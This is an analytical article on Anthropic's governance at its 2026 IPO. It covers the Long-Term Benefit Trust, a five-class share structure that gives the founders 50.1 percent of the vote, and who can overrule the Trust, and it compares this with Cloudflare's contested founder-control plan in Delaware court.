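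### The Trust and the board after May

Ben Bernanke, who ran the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, joined Neil Buddy Shah, Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar on the Trust in July. Cuéllar left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. In October Anthropic named Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, to the Trust, which still had one empty place, Kahn reported.

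Cuéllar's move is a little uncomfortable because trustees are supposed to be independent of management, and he became an Anthropic executive after about seven months of helping to choose the directors who oversee its executives. There is no sign that he went easy on the company in the hope of a job, and he gave up his place on the Trust to take it, but future trustees now know that Anthropic may hire them.

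Stubbs helped discover that the universe's expansion is speeding up, and was Harvard's dean of science from 2018 to 2024. He also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defense. He has written about how hard it is to reproduce AI-assisted research when a model's answer to the same question can change each time.

In its S-1, Anthropic describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Fontaine, Bernanke and Shah cover the last three fairly well, but none of the four trustees has made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the Trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems right, although an experimental physicist may be better than most people at judging whether a safety test measured what it was supposed to.

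Jay Kreps's board seat was still vacant in October, though the trustees may have filled it since. The S-1 names Daniela Amodei as chairperson of the board, which oversees both her and her brother.

### The listing

Anthropic gave the US securities regulator a confidential draft of its S-1 on 1 June and published the document on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026). On 10 November it began its roadshow, in which a company pitches its shares to large investors. It then planned to sell about 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, and some existing stockholders planned to sell another 24 million (Anthropic, 2026).

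The final IPO price was $83. Trading opened on the Nasdaq on 19 November at $111.50, which briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The shares closed that day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

The sale raised $81.3 billion, beating SpaceX's June record of $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). At $83 each, that would be about 980 million shares. The roadshow plan allowed for at most 949 million, including the extra shares the banks could buy, so Anthropic presumably enlarged the sale at the last moment.

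By December the offering was over and anyone could buy Anthropic's stock. The new shareholders had paid a record sum for about 5 percent of the company.

### Five classes of stock

The terms appear in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed two days before trading began. They are nearly identical to those in the October version.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
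| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the general stockholder vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

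Class F consists of a single share, which always has 50.1 percent of the total votes, however many other shares exist. A Class N share generally turns into a Class A share, and gains a vote, when its holder sells it to an unrelated buyer. The holders of Class N probably include Amazon and Google, which had no voting shares in 2024. If they sold all their shares, the sales would create millions of new votes, but the founders would still have 50.1 percent.

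Anthropic calls this structure "novel" and gives governance its own group of risk factors in the filing. The main risk, which is clear from the terms alone, is that stockholders who think the directors give too much weight to the public purpose can't outvote the founders.

Anthropic also told investors that it is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, meaning that one person or group has more than half the votes for directors. Such companies don't need a majority of independent directors or a fully independent nominations committee. Reuters reported that Daniela Amodei sat on Anthropic's nominations committee, which she couldn't have done without that exemption because she is an executive. Prince's business with Anthropic would also have mattered less than at most listed companies, since the board no longer needed to count him as independent.

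### The reported plan and the filing

News of the founders' 50.1 percent had leaked a month before the S-1. On 24 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve the special share. *‘Pledged to donate 80% of our wealth’* (Dina, 2026) describes that report and adds details from TechCrunch.

The filing confirms most of this: the percentage, the lack of any economic value, the Trust's majority and the separate stock for employees. According to the press reports, the founders' control would last only while at least three of the seven kept a minimum stake in Anthropic. Mowshowitz reads the filing similarly, saying the Trust will run the company "once enough founders leave".

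The reports also said that the founders' seats on the board would go from two to three, which fits a board of seven on which the Trust elects four. The third seat is presumably the one that investors used to fill, because their preferred stock would normally become common stock at an IPO. Public shareholders can vote on those three seats too, but they can't outvote the founders if the founders vote together.

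The founders may have more voting power than the reports suggested. Dina wrote that they would hold a combined 50.1 percent of the vote. According to the filing, the Class F share alone carries 50.1 percent, and each founder also owns about 2 percent of the company. If those stakes are all in Class A stock, the founders have about 57 percent of the vote, unless the company's certificate deducts their Class A votes from the Class F share's votes.

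### Counting a vote

Suppose an investor proposes a candidate to replace Dario Amodei as a director, and every member of the public who bought shares in the offering votes for that candidate. For simplicity, suppose the 825 million shares in the amended filing are the only Class A shares.

Those shares then make up 49.9 percent of the vote, so the founders' share must carry 825 million × 50.1 ÷ 49.9, or about 828.3 million votes. Amodei wins by 3.3 million votes. The real number of Class A shares is much larger, but the founders' votes grow in proportion, so the outcome is the same. In practice the margin would be bigger, since many small shareholders never vote.

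Amodei could still lose his job as chief executive, because the board decides that, and the founders' share carries no votes there.

However, the Trust's directors have no majority in practice while Kreps's seat is empty, and filling it would increase the Trust's power more than anything in the S-1. Anthropic promises the Trust a majority of the *authorized* seats, which include empty ones.

### Who can overrule the Trust

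Stein-Perlman complained in 2024 that nobody outside Anthropic knew who held the votes that could change the Trust without its consent. The filing seems to show who holds them. According to Mowshowitz, the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them.

How much protection the employees provide depends on how large a majority the founders would need from them and how they would vote. Some presumably joined Anthropic because of its safety mission and might defend the Trust. But they work for the founders, many will own a lot of stock, and OpenAI's staff got Sam Altman reinstated in 2023 by threatening to quit, without a formal vote. Anthropic's employees would have a vote, so a founder in Altman's position would have a legal route as well as the threat of resignations.

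Anthropic has always defended the override as a safeguard in case the trustees behave badly, and that worry has a precedent. Fortune (2026) compared the Trust with the independent board that Ben & Jerry's kept to guard its social mission after Unilever bought the company. Seven American states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings in the resulting dispute. One critic told Fortune that the board's members could do whatever they wanted, however much it hurt Unilever, and that Unilever couldn't easily remove them.

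Anthropic has given the power to override the trustees to insiders, whom the trustees are supposed to oversee. The insiders will be most tempted to use it when the trustees are doing what the Trust was set up to do. An outside court or regulator could check the trustees without this conflict of interest.

### Whether founder control protects the mission

Technology founders often keep extra votes when they list a company, usually to protect themselves from shareholder pressure. Mark Zuckerberg did so at Meta and Evan Spiegel at Snap, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Anthropic has a stronger case than most for this protection because it has said that it will sometimes put safety ahead of profit.

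Suppose Anthropic delayed a model for three months after a worrying test result, and its shares fell by a third. An activist investor could then buy a stake and run candidates for the board who promised to release models faster. The founders together own about 14 percent of the company, so they might well lose that election if they held ordinary shares, but they can't lose it with Class F.

The activist could have won only three of the seven seats, though, too few to control the board, because the Trust's trustees already had the power to fill the other four. The activist also could not have forced a merger or rewritten Anthropic's public purpose, because Delaware law normally requires both board approval and a stockholder vote for either.

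The Class F share keeps hostile directors off the board, where even a minority can demand information and make life unpleasant for the others. It also works against the Trust, because the founders could vote down a merger with a more cautious company even if the trustees' directors wanted it. Supporters would call this an extra safeguard in case the trustees make a mistake. That is reasonable, but the founders control the safeguard, so it protects the mission only as long as they are right about what the mission requires.

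Kahn reported that critics complain the founders' votes and the Trust together leave public shareholders with little say over strategy. A lot of money depends on that strategy. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) reported in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that the filing showed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand. If the founders have overestimated demand, shareholders will lose a great deal and won't be able to replace the founders.

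One reply is that nobody forced investors to buy. The terms were on the cover of the prospectus, and investors who disliked them could pay less or not buy. This argument works for people who choose their own shares, but less well for savers whose index funds automatically buy every large company.

Shareholders would also be odd representatives for everybody else. Most of them want their shares to go up, so giving them more votes could easily make Anthropic less careful. Someone mainly worried about what AI might do to people who own no stock should want outside regulation, or a Trust that the founders can't overrule, rather than giving the founders' votes to hedge funds.

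The listing made Anthropic more accountable in one small way. Stockholders can sue a Delaware public benefit corporation for failing to balance its duties, but at a private company they need to own at least 2 percent of the shares. At Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion, that meant about $19 billion worth. At a listed company, $2 million worth is enough, or about 20,600 shares at the first day's closing price, so a medium-sized charity could now afford to bring a suit. It would be hard to win, because the law gives directors a lot of room to decide how to strike that balance.

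The founders' defenders can also point out that all seven have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which makes simple greed a less likely motive. The promise does little to make them accountable, though, since people who are indifferent to money can still be wrong or enjoy being in charge.

### Founder control at Cloudflare

While Anthropic was preparing to list, Prince was trying to secure his control of Cloudflare. He and his co-founder Michelle Zatlyn already had enough special voting stock to control the company, but founders normally give up votes as they sell such stock.

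To get around this, Cloudflare asked shareholders to approve a new class of non-voting stock after a special committee of its board looked at possible changes to how the company was owned and governed, according to Quartr's *Cloudflare (NET) Proxy filing summary*. The founders could sell the new stock and keep their voting shares.

Two small Cloudflare shareholders sued in Delaware on 5 June, weeks after Prince's post about Anthropic. Bloomberg Law's *Cloudflare’s Restructuring Draws Legal Challenges From Investors* (2026) quotes their complaint that Prince and Zatlyn would get "the best of both worlds". The shareholders said the founders could sell about $3.6 billion of the new shares without losing any voting power and keep control with a stake as low as 2 percent.

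Another dispute was about the shareholder vote due at the annual meeting on 30 June. One lawsuit argued that Cloudflare's certificate required a two-thirds majority for one of the proposals. According to Quartr, Cloudflare answered that it had described the required vote correctly.

Anat Alon-Beck, a law professor, thought the case might decide how closely courts could still examine deals that entrench founders (Case Western Reserve University, *Law's Alon-Beck said Cloudflare stock case points to corporate overhaul’s blind spots*, 2026). Delaware had changed its law in March 2025 to protect deals in which a company's leaders have a conflict of interest. Broadly, a court should leave such a deal alone if a committee of independent directors had the power to reject it and approved it in good faith.

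At a hearing in August, Cloudflare argued that the plan was a fair way to keep its longtime leaders engaged, according to Law360's *Cloudflare Investors Seek Block On Founder Control Plan*. That is plausible, since investors often value founders, and founders with most of their fortune in one company have good reason to want to sell some of their stock. But the argument doesn't explain why Prince and Zatlyn needed to keep every vote attached to stock they would no longer own.

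On 16 October Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster temporarily blocked the plan. Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization* reported that he found a reasonable chance shareholders could prove the committee had acted to appease the founders rather than to benefit the company. The dispute partly concerned allegations that Prince may have bullied the board into approving the deal, according to Cedar News' *Cloudflare Asks Top Delaware Court to Revive Stock Restructuring* (2026). Nobody has proved those allegations at trial.

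In *Cloudflare's appeal won't fix what's broken in Delaware's Chancery Court*, Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026) argue that the ruling was badly wrong. Laster accepted that the directors were independent and not negligent, and that their work had "all the outward signs of diligent and careful effort", but he doubted their good faith. Sonnenfeld and Tian say he relied partly on the board's use of Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and on the chief executive's known temper. They argue that bad faith in Delaware has always meant knowing misconduct. A 2006 ruling by the state's Supreme Court defined bad faith as "intentional dereliction of duty, a conscious disregard for ...".

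They have a point that the temper and the messages don't prove much on their own, since many honest boards use Signal and many founders shout. But under the same 2006 ruling, in a case about Disney, directors also act in bad faith when they intentionally pursue a purpose other than the company's good. A committee that knowingly set out to please the founders would meet that definition, even if its paperwork was careful. Laster has decided only that the shareholders might be able to prove this happened.

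In early November he allowed Cloudflare to appeal immediately instead of waiting for a trial. Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* reported this and a similar dispute over Meta's plan for non-voting shares, which has a hearing in January. By 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Cloudflare had asked the Delaware Supreme Court to revive its plan. There was no sign of a decision by early December.

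Both companies' plans let founders part with their stock and keep their votes. If Anthropic's seven founders met their pledge by giving away 80 percent of their shares, they would together own less than 3 percent of the company. They could still have 50.1 percent of the vote, as long as enough of them stayed above the reported minimum stake.

Anthropic's version is easier to defend for two reasons. Its new public shareholders knew the terms when they bought, whereas Cloudflare wanted to change the terms for existing shareholders. Anthropic's founders also can't choose most of the directors, so controlling the stockholder vote doesn't give them control of the board.

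The comparison is awkward for Prince, who tells AI companies to think about accountability. When he took that idea from Aristotle, he was thinking about how Cloudflare treats the websites that depend on it, and he could say that shareholders are different because they can sell. But the *Politics* also warns that people who write the rules tend to favor themselves, and Cloudflare's plan would have let its founders take out billions of dollars while staying as hard to remove as before. If the Supreme Court upholds Laster's order, Prince and Zatlyn will keep their current votes but have to give some up as they sell shares.
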